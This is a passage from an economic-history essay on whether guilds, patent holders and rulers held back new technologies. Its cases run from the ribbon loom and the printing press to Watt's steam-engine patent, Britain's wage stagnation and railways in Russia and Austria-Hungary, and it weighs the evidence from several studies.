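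Ogilvie's evidence is broader. Her early work used guild accounts, court records and population registers from Württemberg in south-western Germany, and Epstein objected that Württemberg was not typical of Europe. In *The European Guilds* (2019), she answers that objection with roughly 12,000 qualitative and 5,300 quantitative observations from many countries, on matters such as entry fees, who could join, and disputes with outsiders. She concludes, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Medieval Guilds* (2019), that guilds sometimes benefited the public but mainly enriched their members at the expense of customers and non-members, and reduced threats from innovators.

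A collection like this is biased toward conflict, because disputes produce lawsuits and petitions, while a master who teaches an apprentice a better way to dye wool leaves no record. *Apprenticeship, Flexibility, and Rigidity*, which draws on records from the Southern Netherlands, argues that the opposition between craft and innovation is probably a nineteenth-century invention. Epstein may therefore be right that many guild workshops improved their methods. That would not undermine Ogilvie's findings about who could enter a trade and who paid for the privileges, because her evidence on those questions is much stronger than his.

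Guilds probably accepted improvements that helped existing masters and resisted those that made them unnecessary, such as the ribbon loom, which wove many ribbons at once. Karl Marx listed the bans on it in *Capital* (1867). Cologne banned the loom in 1676, Hamburg's council had one burned in public, and an imperial edict of 1685 prohibited it throughout Germany. Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765. Unlike the story of Elizabeth and the stocking frame, this is a clear case of blocking, because the loom worked and weavers elsewhere were using it.

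Quality standards could also hurt poor customers, even when they did not keep out any machine. Thirsk reports that in 1670 the stocking knitters of Leicester complained about new standards for their goods, arguing that "if none but fine stockings be made the poor must go without".

### Printing in Europe

Printing is a better test than stockings or ribbons because it affected far more of the economy and reached some cities decades before others. Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press with movable type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, printers had opened presses in 205 European cities, and the real price of books had fallen by two-thirds.

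Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, asks whether those cities grew faster than others. He uses population because few records of income by city survive. It is a reasonable substitute, since deaths exceeded births in the towns of the time and a town could grow only by attracting migrants. The study combines catalogues of early books, one of which lists nearly 28,000, with population estimates for European cities. It makes three comparisons:

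- On a simple average, cities that had a press by 1500 grew about 20 percentage points more than other cities over the next hundred years.
- A regression on 495 cities takes account of size, country, ports, rivers, universities, political status and local institutions. An early press goes with a population about 21 percent larger in 1600 than a similar city would have had without one. The same cities had grown no faster than others, to a statistically meaningful degree, between 1400 and 1500.
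- The last comparison uses distance from Mainz, and gives an effect of 78 percent.

Dittmar used distance from Mainz because printers may have picked cities that were going to grow anyway. Good type needed a precise mix of lead, tin and antimony, which at first only a few people in Mainz knew. Most early printers had trained there or learned from someone who had, so cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press, regardless of their growth prospects. Distance from Mainz had no clear relation to city growth before printing but a strong one afterwards. Dittmar found no significant effect when he repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg.

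The evidence that printing helped cities is good, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The standard error of the 78 percent figure is half the size of the estimate, so the 95 percent range runs from almost no effect to a city three times as large as it would otherwise have been. The regression implies that printing explains 18 percent of city growth in the sixteenth century, while the distance method implies 68 percent.

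The gains were also uneven. Ports with presses grew much faster than ports without them, though only 16 ports in the comparison had a press. In cities without a port, the effect was small and statistically insignificant. Dittmar attributes the difference to the arithmetic textbooks and merchants' handbooks that presses printed, which were most useful where people traded over long distances. Some of the growth may also have come at the expense of other towns, since people who moved to a printing city added to its population but not to Europe's. Dittmar argues that such losses were not important, but the economic historian Gregory Clark found no sign that printing affected Europe's overall productivity.

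Nobody had much power to keep others out of early printing. The trade was too new for guild rules to cover it, and governments mostly left it alone. Gutenberg tried to keep the technique secret, and when one of his partners died, he sent a servant to take the press apart before the heirs could get hold of it. Such secrecy slowed the spread of printing but did not stop it, as did the cost of equipment, which could equal four to ten years of a craftsman's wages. Many cities had only one printing firm, according to an LSE blog article, but that firm could rarely stop a second from opening.

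Dittmar's study therefore measures what a city gained from having the printing press. Evidence of what cities lost when a few people controlled it would have to come from places where rulers restricted printing, as England's did in the sixteenth century. A royal charter of 1557 gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, control of most printing, and a decree of 1586 confined presses almost entirely to London. The crown wanted censorship and the guild wanted to limit competition. Presses spread to provincial towns after the licensing law lapsed in 1695.

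### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

The Ottoman Empire, the usual example of a state that blocked printing outright, had presses by the 1490s. Jewish refugees from Spain printed Hebrew books in Istanbul, and Armenian and Greek presses followed. But no press in the empire printed books in Turkish, then written in Arabic script, until the official Ibrahim Müteferrika obtained Sultan Ahmed III's permission in 1727, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg.

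Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin (2012), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, attribute the delay to the sultans' need for religious support. People pay taxes more willingly to a ruler they consider legitimate, and Muslim religious scholars told them the sultan was legitimate. The scholars had this influence partly because people depended on them for religious knowledge, which cheap books would have made easier to get elsewhere.

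Suppose a sultan raises 100 a year in taxes and, with the support of religious scholars, spends 20 on collecting them. Printing would raise tax revenue to 110 but weaken the scholars, so collection would cost 35. The sultan would keep 80 without printing and 75 with it, so he would restrict printing. This is close to the political replacement effect, except that the ruler stands to lose religious backing.

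The theory explains why the Ottomans adopted guns quickly, since cannon did not compete with scholars. It also explains why European rulers treated printing differently. In this account, they depended much less on the Church for legitimacy by 1450, so they had less to lose from the press. The sultans relented in the eighteenth century because they had found other sources of support. The theory is also consistent with the terms of Müteferrika's permission, which excluded the Koran and other core religious works.

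Kathryn Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, doubts that the sultans banned printing. Historians have often written that Bayezid II in the 1480s and Selim I in 1515 forbade it on pain of death. Schwartz traces the claim to European writers, above all the French traveller André Thevet, who published it in 1584. Nobody has found either decree. Like the story of Elizabeth's reply to Lee, the claim depends on a report written long after the event, which later authors copied from one another. A surviving decree from 1588 protected European merchants who imported printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish.

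Schwartz also objects to the assumption that every society would have adopted printing unless someone prevented it. The Ottomans had a large and respected trade in handwritten books, and few people could read, so there may have been too little demand for printed ones. Printing in Arabic script also needed several hundred different pieces of type, because letters change shape with their position in a word. Müteferrika printed only 17 titles, and roughly three in ten copies were still unsold when he died in the 1740s. His press then stood almost idle until the 1780s, although the sultans had already accepted printing.

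Those idle decades are the best evidence for low demand, but they are not a fair test of it, because Müteferrika was not allowed to print religious books, which would probably have sold best. The lack of cheap books may also have contributed to low literacy. But if demand was as low as this explanation requires, a ban would have made little difference.

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin are probably right that rulers and scholars cared about who printed religious texts, and the terms of 1727 support them. Their theory could hold without a death penalty, since printers may stay away if they expect trouble. But that expectation leaves few records, and it is hard to tell whether printers stayed away because of it or because they lacked customers. The evidence is too thin to show that sultans held printing back for almost three centuries.

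### Which links the cases support

The ribbon loom is the clearest case of blocking, but ribbons were a small part of the economy. The evidence that anyone blocked printing, which mattered much more, is weaker.

| Case | Control | Blocking | Harm to most people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilds | Strong inside many towns, weaker outside | Clear for the ribbon loom, disputed in general | Likely for customers and excluded workers; better training may have made up for some of it |
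| English royal monopolies | Strong until 1624 | Clear against rival sellers, but seldom against new technology | Likely, through higher prices |
| Stocking frame | Weak, even after the charters of 1657 and 1663 | No documented case | No good evidence |
| Early printing in Europe | Weak; trade secrets and high costs only | Little before 1500 | Not tested, though cities with presses gained |
| Ottoman printing in Turkish | Strong over religious books in 1727, uncertain before | Unproven before 1727, partial afterwards | Possible, if enough people wanted printed books |

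## Steam power and factories in Britain, 1769–1850

In 1769 James Watt used the Statute of Monopolies' exception for inventors to patent an improvement to the steam engine. The patent gave Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, control of the best engines in Britain until 1800. In the same period factories began to replace workshops, and for decades wages grew more slowly than output. Control of the engine and the slow growth of wages are separate issues, because a monopoly can slow a technology without doing workers much harm, and workers may gain little even when anyone can use the technology.

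### Watt's patent

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. It filled a cylinder with steam, then cooled the cylinder to condense the steam, and air pressure pushed the piston into the vacuum. Reheating the cylinder at every stroke used a lot of coal. Watt's engine condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot.

Watt's patent would have expired in 1783, but in 1775 he told Parliament that he had not earned enough from the invention and needed money to improve it, and Parliament extended the patent to 1800. Boldrin and Levine (2008), in *Against Intellectual Monopoly*, write that Edmund Burke spoke eloquently against the extension in the name of economic freedom. The legal scholar Phillip Johnson (2016), in *The Myth of Mr Burke and Mr Watt*, found no evidence that Burke spoke at all. Burke did oppose the bill, probably to please constituents in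 Bristol, but in the same session he backed a friend's bill to extend a patent on porcelain. The Commons also rejected an amendment for a sort of compulsory licence, which requires a patent owner to let others use the invention, free or for a set fee. A set fee could have paid Watt without letting him turn rivals away.

The partners' first important market was Cornwall, where copper and tin mines had to bring in coal by sea from Wales. Nuvolari's *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001; journal version 2004) describes the terms. Boulton and Watt supplied drawings, supervision and a few parts at cost, and took their profit as a yearly payment of one third of the value of the fuel saved compared with a Newcomen engine. If a mine's coal cost £3,000 a year with a Newcomen engine and £1,200 with Watt's, the mine would pay the partners £600 of the £1,800 saved and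 keep £1,200.

Mine owners liked the arrangement at first but came to hate it. The payments were highest in winter, when the mines had the most water to pump and produced the least ore, and owners learned what they owed only after it fell due. Cornish engineers also had their own improvements, but they could not use them freely because Boulton and Watt refused to license the condenser to them.

The best known of these engineers was Jonathan Hornblower, who in 1781 patented a compound engine, which uses the same steam in two cylinders in turn. When Watt heard of it, he wrote that the partners might hold off the threat for some years "by the blessed chicanery of the Law". According to Technics History's *High Pressure, Part 2* (2022), the young engineer Richard Trevithick began a series of court battles in 1792 on behalf of Edward Bull's competing design, and he and Bull had lost them all by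 1796. Some mines built pirate engines anyway. The courts upheld Watt's patent again in 1799.

### Did the patent hold back better engines?

Boldrin and Levine argue that James Watt's patent delayed the Industrial Revolution by as much as two decades. By their figures, Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year during the patent and more than 4,000 a year in the thirty years after it expired. Fuel efficiency changed little while the patent was in force and rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835.

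The horsepower figures are weak evidence, since any growing industry adds more in later decades than in earlier ones. In *The British Patent System during the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1852*, Bottomley (2016) finds no change in the growth trend of engine installation while the patent was in force, and notes that Boulton and Watt built less than a quarter of the engines installed in that period. Their share proves less than Bottomley suggests, because the patent did not cover Newcomen engines, which anyone could build. Boulton and Watt could have built a modest share of all engines and still tightly controlled the efficient ones.

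Fuel efficiency is a better test. Engineers measured it by an engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. Nuvolari collects the following figures.

| Engine | Duty, in millions |
|---|---|
| John Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1772 | 9.45 |
| Watt's first pumping engines | 18 |
| Watt's engine once he had settled the design | 26 |
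| Cornish engines around 1821 | 28 on average, 47 for the best |
| Cornish engines by 1844 | over 50 on average, over 100 for the best |

Watt nearly tripled the best earlier figure. After his patent lapsed, Cornish engineers doubled the average and quadrupled the best, though the average engine still fell well short of a fivefold improvement on Watt.

The improvement began about a decade after the patent ended in 1800. In the meantime, Cornish mine owners enjoyed not having to pay Boulton and Watt and neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers began to publish a monthly report, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, on the design, operation and duty of each engine, so everyone could see which designs worked best. Trevithick soon put up a high-pressure engine, did not patent it, and let others copy it. Cornish engineers then worked mostly without patents. They took out only 14 of the 873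 British steam engine patents between 1750 and 1852, although theirs was probably the liveliest engineering community in the country.

Nuvolari concludes that Watt's patent was highly damaging to innovation and that open sharing sped it up. The second claim has better support, but Cornwall was unusually well suited to sharing. Investors there typically held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the whole district. Mines hired engineers one job at a time, and a good published performance figure helped an engineer get the next job. Nobody understood the theory of the steam engine well, so engineers had to learn from one another's trials. An industry without these features might have neglected its engines for ten years after a patent ended and still not started sharing improvements.

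Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, agree that high-pressure steam developed only after Watt's patent expired but deny that the patent caused the delay. Many people thought high-pressure engines too dangerous. The patent may even have hastened their development by giving Trevithick a reason to revive an idea that others considered obsolete. A high-pressure engine can release its used steam into the air, so it needs no condenser and did not infringe the patent. According to a summary in Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010), Selgin and Turner also argue that English law did not allow patents on general ideas, so Watt's covered a particular device and not steam power itself.

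This is a good answer to the claim that the patent blocked all high-pressure engines, but it does not apply to the Cornish engine, which saved fuel by combining high pressure with a condenser. Before 1800, anyone who built such an engine would have needed Boulton and Watt's permission.

Historians also disagree about how willing Boulton and Watt were to license their patent. Nuvolari says they refused licences. In *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?* (2021), Bottomley uses new archive material to argue that they were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license. He says Hornblower's engines worked badly until the 1790s and the partners mostly ignored them. Once the engines became a serious alternative, Boulton and Watt collected royalties from the mines using them rather than shutting the engines down. Bottomley accepts that the royalties discouraged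 adoption, so blocking did occur, though in this case it was more like a tax than a ban.

Any delay the patent caused in the spread of steam power would have had almost no effect on output before 1830. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) estimates that steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points a year between 1850 and 1870. If the patent did set steam back by twenty years, most of the loss came after 1830, and output per worker in 1850 might otherwise have been about 8 percent higher. That would be a large loss, but the evidence for so long a delay is poor.

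The extension is harder to defend than the original patent. Boulton might not have put money into an unfinished engine with only eight years of protection left. That is a reason for some extension, but hardly for seventeen extra years without any duty to license.

### Output and wages

The patent cannot explain what happened to wages. On the figures in Allen (2009), *Engels' pause*, real wages did not grow at all between 1800 and 1830, when anyone could build Watt's engine and many cotton firms competed with one another. (Real wages are wages adjusted for the cost of living.)

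Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1844. From 1780 to 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. By Allen's account, the rate of profit roughly doubled in the first half of the nineteenth century, and labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half.

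Gregory Clark reached much more favourable results. Crafts reports that Clark's series has real wages rising by 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840. There are two main reasons for the difference:

- Clark built a new index of consumer prices. Allen accepts that some of its parts improve on the older index by Charles Feinstein but thinks others are worse. An index that uses the best parts of both comes out much closer to Feinstein's.
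- Clark believes that people hid more income from the tax collector around 1801 than earlier historians allowed. A higher starting point means slower growth afterwards, so Clark has output per person rising by 29 percent between 1760 and 1860, where an earlier estimate by Crafts had 73 percent. Faster wages and slower output together make workers the main winners.

Clark's case for hidden income relies on rents from new lettings. Allen objects that new rents run ahead of average rents when prices are rising, as they were during the wars with France. If a house on an old lease costs £10 a year and the one next door has just been let for £15, the new rent is a poor guide to what most people pay. Estimates from the time also support the older, lower figure for national income. Allen's argument seems stronger, and even Clark's wage series shows a pause in growth.

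But Allen's headline figures exaggerate the gap. Using Allen's method, Crafts recalculated the growth of output per worker and got 39 percent instead of 46. He then combined newer estimates of national income with Allen's cost-of-living index to produce the levels below (1770 = 100).

| Year | Output per worker | Wages relative to the cost of living | Wages relative to the prices of what Britain produced |
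|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 |

The last two columns differ because workers did not buy the same mix of goods that Britain produced. Suppose a weaver's wage rises by 10 percent, the price of bread and rent also rises by 10 percent, and the price of cotton cloth falls by 20 percent. The weaver can buy little more than before, but the mill owner has to sell far more cloth to pay the wage. So workers' living standards can stagnate while their share of national income does not fall. In Crafts' estimates, labour's share was 56 percent in 1800 and 60 percent in 1860. The share going to profits rose, mostly at the expense of landowners.

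Some of the missing gain went to foreigners who bought cheap British cloth. The prices of British exports fell so far relative to the prices of imports that a given quantity of exports bought about 44 percent fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801.

Averages also hide the collapse of some trades. Handloom weavers' pay first rose, from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, because machines made yarn cheap while people still wove it by hand. The power loom then cut their pay back to 75 pence by 1830, and the number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

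### Capital, population and food

Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. In early industrial Britain, employers could not easily substitute capital for labour or the reverse. Suppose a mill town has £10,000 of machinery, buildings and housing. New methods would let the same workers produce 50% more, but only with £15,000 of capital. Until someone saves the additional £5,000, capital is scarce, its owners earn high profits, and workers gain little. Wages rise once that money has been saved.

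In the model, capitalists save about 20 percent of their profits and landlords about 14 percent of their rents. Workers save nothing, as surviving household budgets suggest. A shift of income towards profits therefore raises investment. Actual investment rose from about 6 percent of national income in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. Allen also argues that wages could not have kept up with productivity, because the economy needed the savings that came from high profits.

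That last step is doubtful. If capitalists saved only a fifth of their profits, they could have paid for the same machines with a smaller shift of income by saving more. Allen set the model's parameters from the income shares of 1770 and 1860, and it then reproduced the timing of the changes in between, which is a success. But he found that the model works almost as well when refitted to Clark's wages, so its fit is not strong evidence for either history of wages.

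Population growth probably did much to hold wages down. It rose from about 0.4 percent a year before 1770 to 1.1 percent a year in the next half century. Crafts estimates that in earlier times the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but wages rose by 12 percent between 1770 and 1820. When Allen ran his model without population growth, the pause disappeared. However, he points out that the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth cannot be the whole explanation.

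Other historians blame the pause on bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars, which raised food prices, and on the Corn Laws, which kept grain expensive until their repeal in 1846. Allen sets these aside because his model reproduces the pause without them. They may still have contributed, because food took a large part of a worker's budget.

### Bargaining power and the direction of technology

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson attribute the delay to who held power. They reject the "productivity bandwagon", the idea that better machines automatically raise wages. They argue that wages follow productivity only if new technology makes employers want more workers and those workers are strong enough to claim part of the gain, and they apply the same argument to AI.

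The first condition depends on what an additional worker contributes. Suppose 100 people in a mill make 1,000 yards of cloth a day, and new machines let 50 people make 1,200. Output per worker rises from 10 yards to 24. But if the machines need only 50 people, a fifty-first adds nothing, and the owner has no reason to raise pay to attract one. Acemoglu and Johnson think much early textile machinery had this effect. Later technology, above all the railways, created many new jobs for drivers, builders, engineers and clerks.

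As for the second condition, workers in 1800 had very little power. Few could vote, the Combination Acts banned unions until 1824, and a worker who left a job early could go to prison. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that unions, wider voting rights and factory laws later changed this. Their argument is about narrow control of the law and the workplace more than control of the machines, which many rival firms owned.

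The dates fit the first condition better than the second. In Crafts' table, wages relative to the cost of living rose by 30 percent between 1830 and 1850. Railway building expanded rapidly in those years, but many working men in towns got the vote only in 1867, and unions gained secure legal status only in 1871. Protest and the early factory laws may have helped before then, but they seem unlikely to have produced so large a rise. Bargaining power is a more plausible reason why wages grew faster than output per worker after 1860, when Allen estimates they grew by 1.6 and 1.0 percent a year respectively, with wages measured in real terms.

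Crafts, writing before the book appeared, rejected the wider use of this period as a warning about machines replacing workers. He argued that productivity grew too slowly before 1830 for anyone to gain much. New kinds of work also appeared early. The share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6 percent in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. For workers as a whole, at least, this weakens the claim that wages stagnated because machines made workers unnecessary, but the claim is clearly right for the handloom weavers.

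### High wages and cheap coal

Acemoglu and Johnson treat the direction of technology as a choice that powerful people make. Allen's book *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) offers a less political explanation. *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came* summarises the book as arguing that people adopted the great inventions when and where prices made them a good investment. Britain had expensive labour, cheap energy and fairly cheap capital, so it paid to build machines that burned coal and saved labour.

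Suppose a machine does the work of eight people and costs 40 pence a day to own, before fuel. In a British town where each worker costs 12 pence a day and the machine burns 20 pence of coal, it costs 60 pence a day in total and saves 96 pence in wages. In a French town where each worker costs 8 pence a day and the same coal costs 60 pence, it costs 100 pence and saves 64 pence, so a manufacturer there would lose money by buying it.

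Allen's high-wage argument is compatible with the pause, because he claims that British wages were already among the highest in the world in the eighteenth century, not that they were rising quickly. A more serious objection, from the economic historian Jane Humphries, is that hand spinners were mostly women and children on very low pay, so saving their labour was a weak reason to mechanise spinning.

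The history of the steam engine fits Allen's account better. Owners of coal mines could afford to run the wasteful Newcomen engine because their fuel was cheap. In Cornwall, coal was expensive enough to justify paying Watt for his more efficient design and later improving on it. Prices can keep a technology out of a country whose rulers would welcome it, so slow adoption alone is not evidence that anyone blocked it.

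## Railways and factories in Russia and Austria-Hungary, 1825–1914

In 1850 the United States had 14,518 km of railway, Britain 9,797 km and Germany 5,856 km. The Habsburg Empire, which became Austria-Hungary in 1867, had 1,357 km. Russia had only 501 km, despite having far more people than any of them. Acemoglu and Robinson began their paper on political losers with these figures and based much of their theory on Russia and the Habsburg Empire. They argue that the rulers in Vienna and St Petersburg held back railways and factories because they feared losing power.

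### What the rulers feared

Francis I came to the Habsburg throne in 1792, a year before French revolutionaries executed his aunt, Marie Antoinette. In their 2002 draft, Acemoglu and Robinson quote historians who say that high officials under Francis expected factories to create a working class that would carry revolutionary ideas. These officials preferred to keep people on the land. Francis reportedly rejected plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country".

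Nicholas I of Russia became tsar in December 1825 and immediately faced a revolt by army officers. His finance minister, Egor Kankrin, objected that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel, thus fostering the restless spirit of our age". The economic historian Paul Gregory writes that the Russian state expected that industry would gather discontented workers in cities and that railways would help them move around.

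Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the elites of Russia and Austria-Hungary had more to fear than others because landowners there still lived off the forced labour of peasants, and the absolute monarchies had few supporters outside the nobility. In Britain, forced labour had long disappeared and many aristocrats had money in trade as well as land. Prussia began to free its serfs in 1807.

Russia changed its policy after it lost the Crimean War of 1853–56 to an alliance that included Britain and France. It had no railway south of Moscow to carry troops and supplies to the front. Alexander II, who succeeded Nicholas in 1855, freed the serfs and started a large railway programme, and by 1870 Russia had more than 10,000 km of track. Acemoglu and Robinson date the change in the Habsburg lands to the revolutions of 1848.

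Japan's rulers also acted under threat, after American warships arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. The government that took power in 1868 welcomed the technology but kept control in a few hands, much as Egypt's generals later did. It stripped the regional lords of their power, left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the state, and adopted a constitution on the Prussian model that kept an oligarchy in charge.

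The tsars' fears were reasonable. Russia's burst of industrial growth ended in a wave of strikes in 1902–03, and revolution followed in 1905. But Russia was also losing a war with Japan that year, and its peasants had grievances about land that had little to do with factories.

### What the two governments did about railways

The two governments' actions fit the theory less well than their officials' fears do.

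Francis's remark about revolution comes from an article that the historian Jerome Blum published in 1943, more than a century after the emperor's death. In 1824 Francis had given the engineer Franz Anton von Gerstner a 50-year privilege to build a railway from Budweis in Bohemia to Linz on the Danube. Horses pulled the wagons, so the grant is little evidence of what Francis thought of steam, but it shows that he did not object to rails as such.

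In April 1835, six weeks after Emperor Francis died, the banker Salomon Rothschild petitioned to build a steam railway north from Vienna, and the new emperor gave permission within a year. The timing suggests that Francis had been an obstacle, but he cannot have delayed steam railways for long, because Germany's first one opened only in December 1835. The first section of Rothschild's line opened in late 1837, the same year as a short line that Gerstner built outside St Petersburg. Prussia's first steam railway followed in 1838.

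Acemoglu and Robinson write that the government of Prince Metternich, the leading minister until 1848, kept to Emperor Francis's policies. This seems wrong for railways. Rothschild and another banker, Georg Sina, built the first main lines out of Vienna with official permission. In December 1841 the government decided to build trunk lines itself, and by 1845 trains ran from Vienna to Prague. Acemoglu and Robinson have better evidence on factories. As *Why Nations Fail* reports, Francis banned new factories in Vienna in 1802, but that ban did not stop cotton mills from spreading in Bohemia.

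Russia built at least three railway lines under Nicholas, although the 2002 draft states that it built only one. They were Gerstner's, one from Warsaw to the Habsburg border, and one of about 650 km from St Petersburg to Moscow. Nicholas, who had the most to lose from a revolution, ordered the Moscow line in 1842 over the objections of most of his ministers, including Kankrin, the finance minister. Kankrin objected partly on economic grounds, because he thought the money would do more good in farming.

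Nicholas had good reason to like railways, since they could carry soldiers. In 1849 some of the Russian troops who helped the Habsburgs crush the Hungarian revolution travelled part of the way by train. Acemoglu and Robinson's model applies only if innovation makes a ruler easier to remove, and it is not obvious that railways did. Even so, Nicholas built very little track in thirty years for a ruler who could give orders to everyone, and his officials' fears may be part of the reason.

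Prussia is a more serious problem for the theory. By Acemoglu and Robinson's own account, the Junkers were suspicious of railways and hostile to industry until they allied with the middle class in the 1850s. Yet in 1850 Germany already had more than four times as much track as the Habsburg Empire. Germany was then a collection of separate states. None of them could keep railways out of the others, and a state that refused a line risked losing trade to routes around it. This explains the railways by weak control over the technology rather than by the Junkers' sense of security.

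Prussia provides one good example of political fear slowing a railway. A law of 1820 required the king to get an assembly's consent for new state loans, and Prussia's kings did not want to summon one. Frederick William IV, who did not oppose railways, finally did so in 1847 to pay for a line to East Prussia. The delegates refused him the money unless he let them meet regularly, and he was reluctant to share power with them.

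### How far the two empires fell behind

The 2002 draft includes Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per head and Angus Maddison's estimates of total output per head. In both, Britain's level in 1900 equals 100.

| Country | Industry, 1800 | Industry, 1860 | Industry, 1913 | All output, 1820 | All output, 1870 | All output, 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16 | 64 | 115 | 38 | 71 | 110 |
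| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 | 25 | 43 | 86 |
| France | 9 | 20 | 59 | 27 | 40 | 75 |
| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 11 | 32 | 28* | 41* | 76* |
| Italy | 8 | 10 | 26 | 24 | 32 | 55 |
| Spain | 7 | 11 | 22 | 23 | 28 | 49 |
| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 | 16 | 23 | 33 |
| Japan | 7 | 7 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 29 |

*Austria only, which was much richer than the rest of the empire.

Most of the Habsburg Empire's industrial gap with Germany opened after 1860. The empire had fallen behind Britain early on, but so had every other country, and in 1860 its industrial output per head was level with Spain's and not far behind Germany's. After that, German output per head grew almost sixfold and the Habsburg figure less than threefold. This timing is hard to explain by rulers blocking industry until about 1850 and then letting it in, since one would then expect the empire to fall behind before 1850 and catch up afterwards. The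 early blocking may still have had delayed effects.

Japan also fits Acemoglu and Robinson's argument poorly. They contrast its rapid modernisation with Russia's resistance, but the two countries had the same industrial output per head in 1913. Japan had started later and from a slightly lower level in 1860, so it did grow a little faster, but the difference is small for two countries that are supposed to illustrate opposite policies.

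Historians agree less about the causes of slow Habsburg growth than the draft suggests when it describes state opposition as the consensus explanation. In *The Economic Rise of the Habsburg Empire, 1750–1914* (1984), the economic historian David Good argued that modern growth began in the western provinces well before 1848 and continued gradually, without a sudden take-off. Max-Stephan Schulze later produced less favorable figures for the years after 1870, with a long period of near-stagnation in the Austrian half of the empire after the financial crash of 1873. They disagree about how well the economy did, but neither describes a surge in growth once the state dropped its opposition.

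### Poverty, terrain and capital

A railway costs about the same to build whether the people near it are rich or poor. Suppose a 100 km line costs £100,000 a year to finance and run. If 500,000 people live near it and each spends 5 shillings a year on fares and freight, it takes in £125,000 a year. With only 200,000 people spending 2 shillings each, it takes in £20,000, and no private company will build it.

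Much of Russia was in that second position. By Maddison's estimates, its output per head in 1870 was about a third of Britain's. Its people were also spread over enormous distances. Poverty and distance probably explain a good deal of Russia's figure for 1850. Spain, which was richer than Russia, had only 28 km of railway that year, although its government had been granting railway concessions since the 1830s.

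Poverty is a less convincing explanation for the western Habsburg lands, which were about as rich as Germany. Mountains were a bigger obstacle there. The railway from Vienna to Trieste, the empire's main port, had to cross the Semmering pass, and the line over the pass did not open until 1854.

Capital was scarce for the state but not always for private builders. When Rothschild offered shares in his northern line in 1836, investors applied for several times the number available. The government was so short of money that it sold most of its railways to private companies in the later 1850s. It favoured industry by then, so the sale shows that a lack of funds could hold back a willing government.

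### The end of serfdom

Serfdom may also have kept Russia poor, whether or not its rulers objected to railways. Historians disagree about how much harm it did. *Labor and Dependence on Russian Estates*, a chapter by Alessandro Stanziani, contrasts the traditional view that forced labour restricted trade and growth with the view that an economy can grow under forced labour or even slavery. Some historians also point out that landlords could pay for new projects when credit was scarce and could feed their peasants during a famine.

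Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, tested whether serfdom held people back, using data on the provinces of European Russia before and after the emancipation of 1861. Their 2017 draft describes the method. In 1858 serfs made up 43 percent of the rural population in the 46 provinces, ranging from 0.1 percent in Arkhangelsk to 83 percent in Mogilev. Most other peasants lived on state land and owed fixed payments. If serfdom did hold people back, its end should have helped most in the provinces with the largest share of serfs.

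Suppose that after 1861 harvests rise 5 percent above their earlier trend in a province where 10 percent of people were serfs, and 15 percent above it in a province where 70 percent were. A difference of 60 percentage points in serfdom then goes with a difference of 10 points in harvests, or one point for every six. At that rate, ending serfdom would add about 7.5 percent to harvests in a province where 45 percent of people were serfs.

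That comparison would mislead if provinces with many serfs were about to improve anyway. Markevich and Zhuravskaya therefore also used differences between provinces that dated from 1764, when Catherine the Great took over the monasteries' lands and the serfs on them became state peasants. Provinces where monasteries had owned a lot of land had fewer serfs a century later, for reasons that had little to do with their prospects in the 1860s.

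The end of serfdom raised Russia's GDP by 17.7 percent in the second half of the nineteenth century, according to *This land is my land* (2018), the American Economic Association's summary of the published study. Output rose by 16 percent in farming and 37 percent in industry. Children born into former serf families after emancipation grew up 0.78 cm taller than they would have under serfdom, which suggests that they ate better.

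About three-quarters of the effect of emancipation came within ten years, which is too fast for new factories or schools to explain. The most likely cause is that landlords lost the power to raise peasants' dues. Suppose a serf grows 10 sacks of grain and owes 4. If he works harder and grows 13, the landlord may see this and demand 7 the next year, so the serf has no reason to try. Once the law fixes the dues at 4, he keeps the extra 3 sacks.

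The land reform that followed cancelled almost half the gain in grain productivity. It showed that wider ownership does not guarantee good incentives. The reform gave land to village communes, many of which redistributed the plots from time to time, so a family that improved its field might lose it.

The evidence that emancipation helped is strong, but how much it helped is less certain. The 2017 draft put the gain in height at 1.35 cm, well above the published figure. It also estimated that freeing the serfs in 1820 would have made Russia about 50 percent richer by 1913, but this estimate depends on many assumptions about growth in between. The measure of grain productivity is the harvest divided by the seed sown, because no comparable figures exist for labour, so some of the productivity gain may reflect longer hours.

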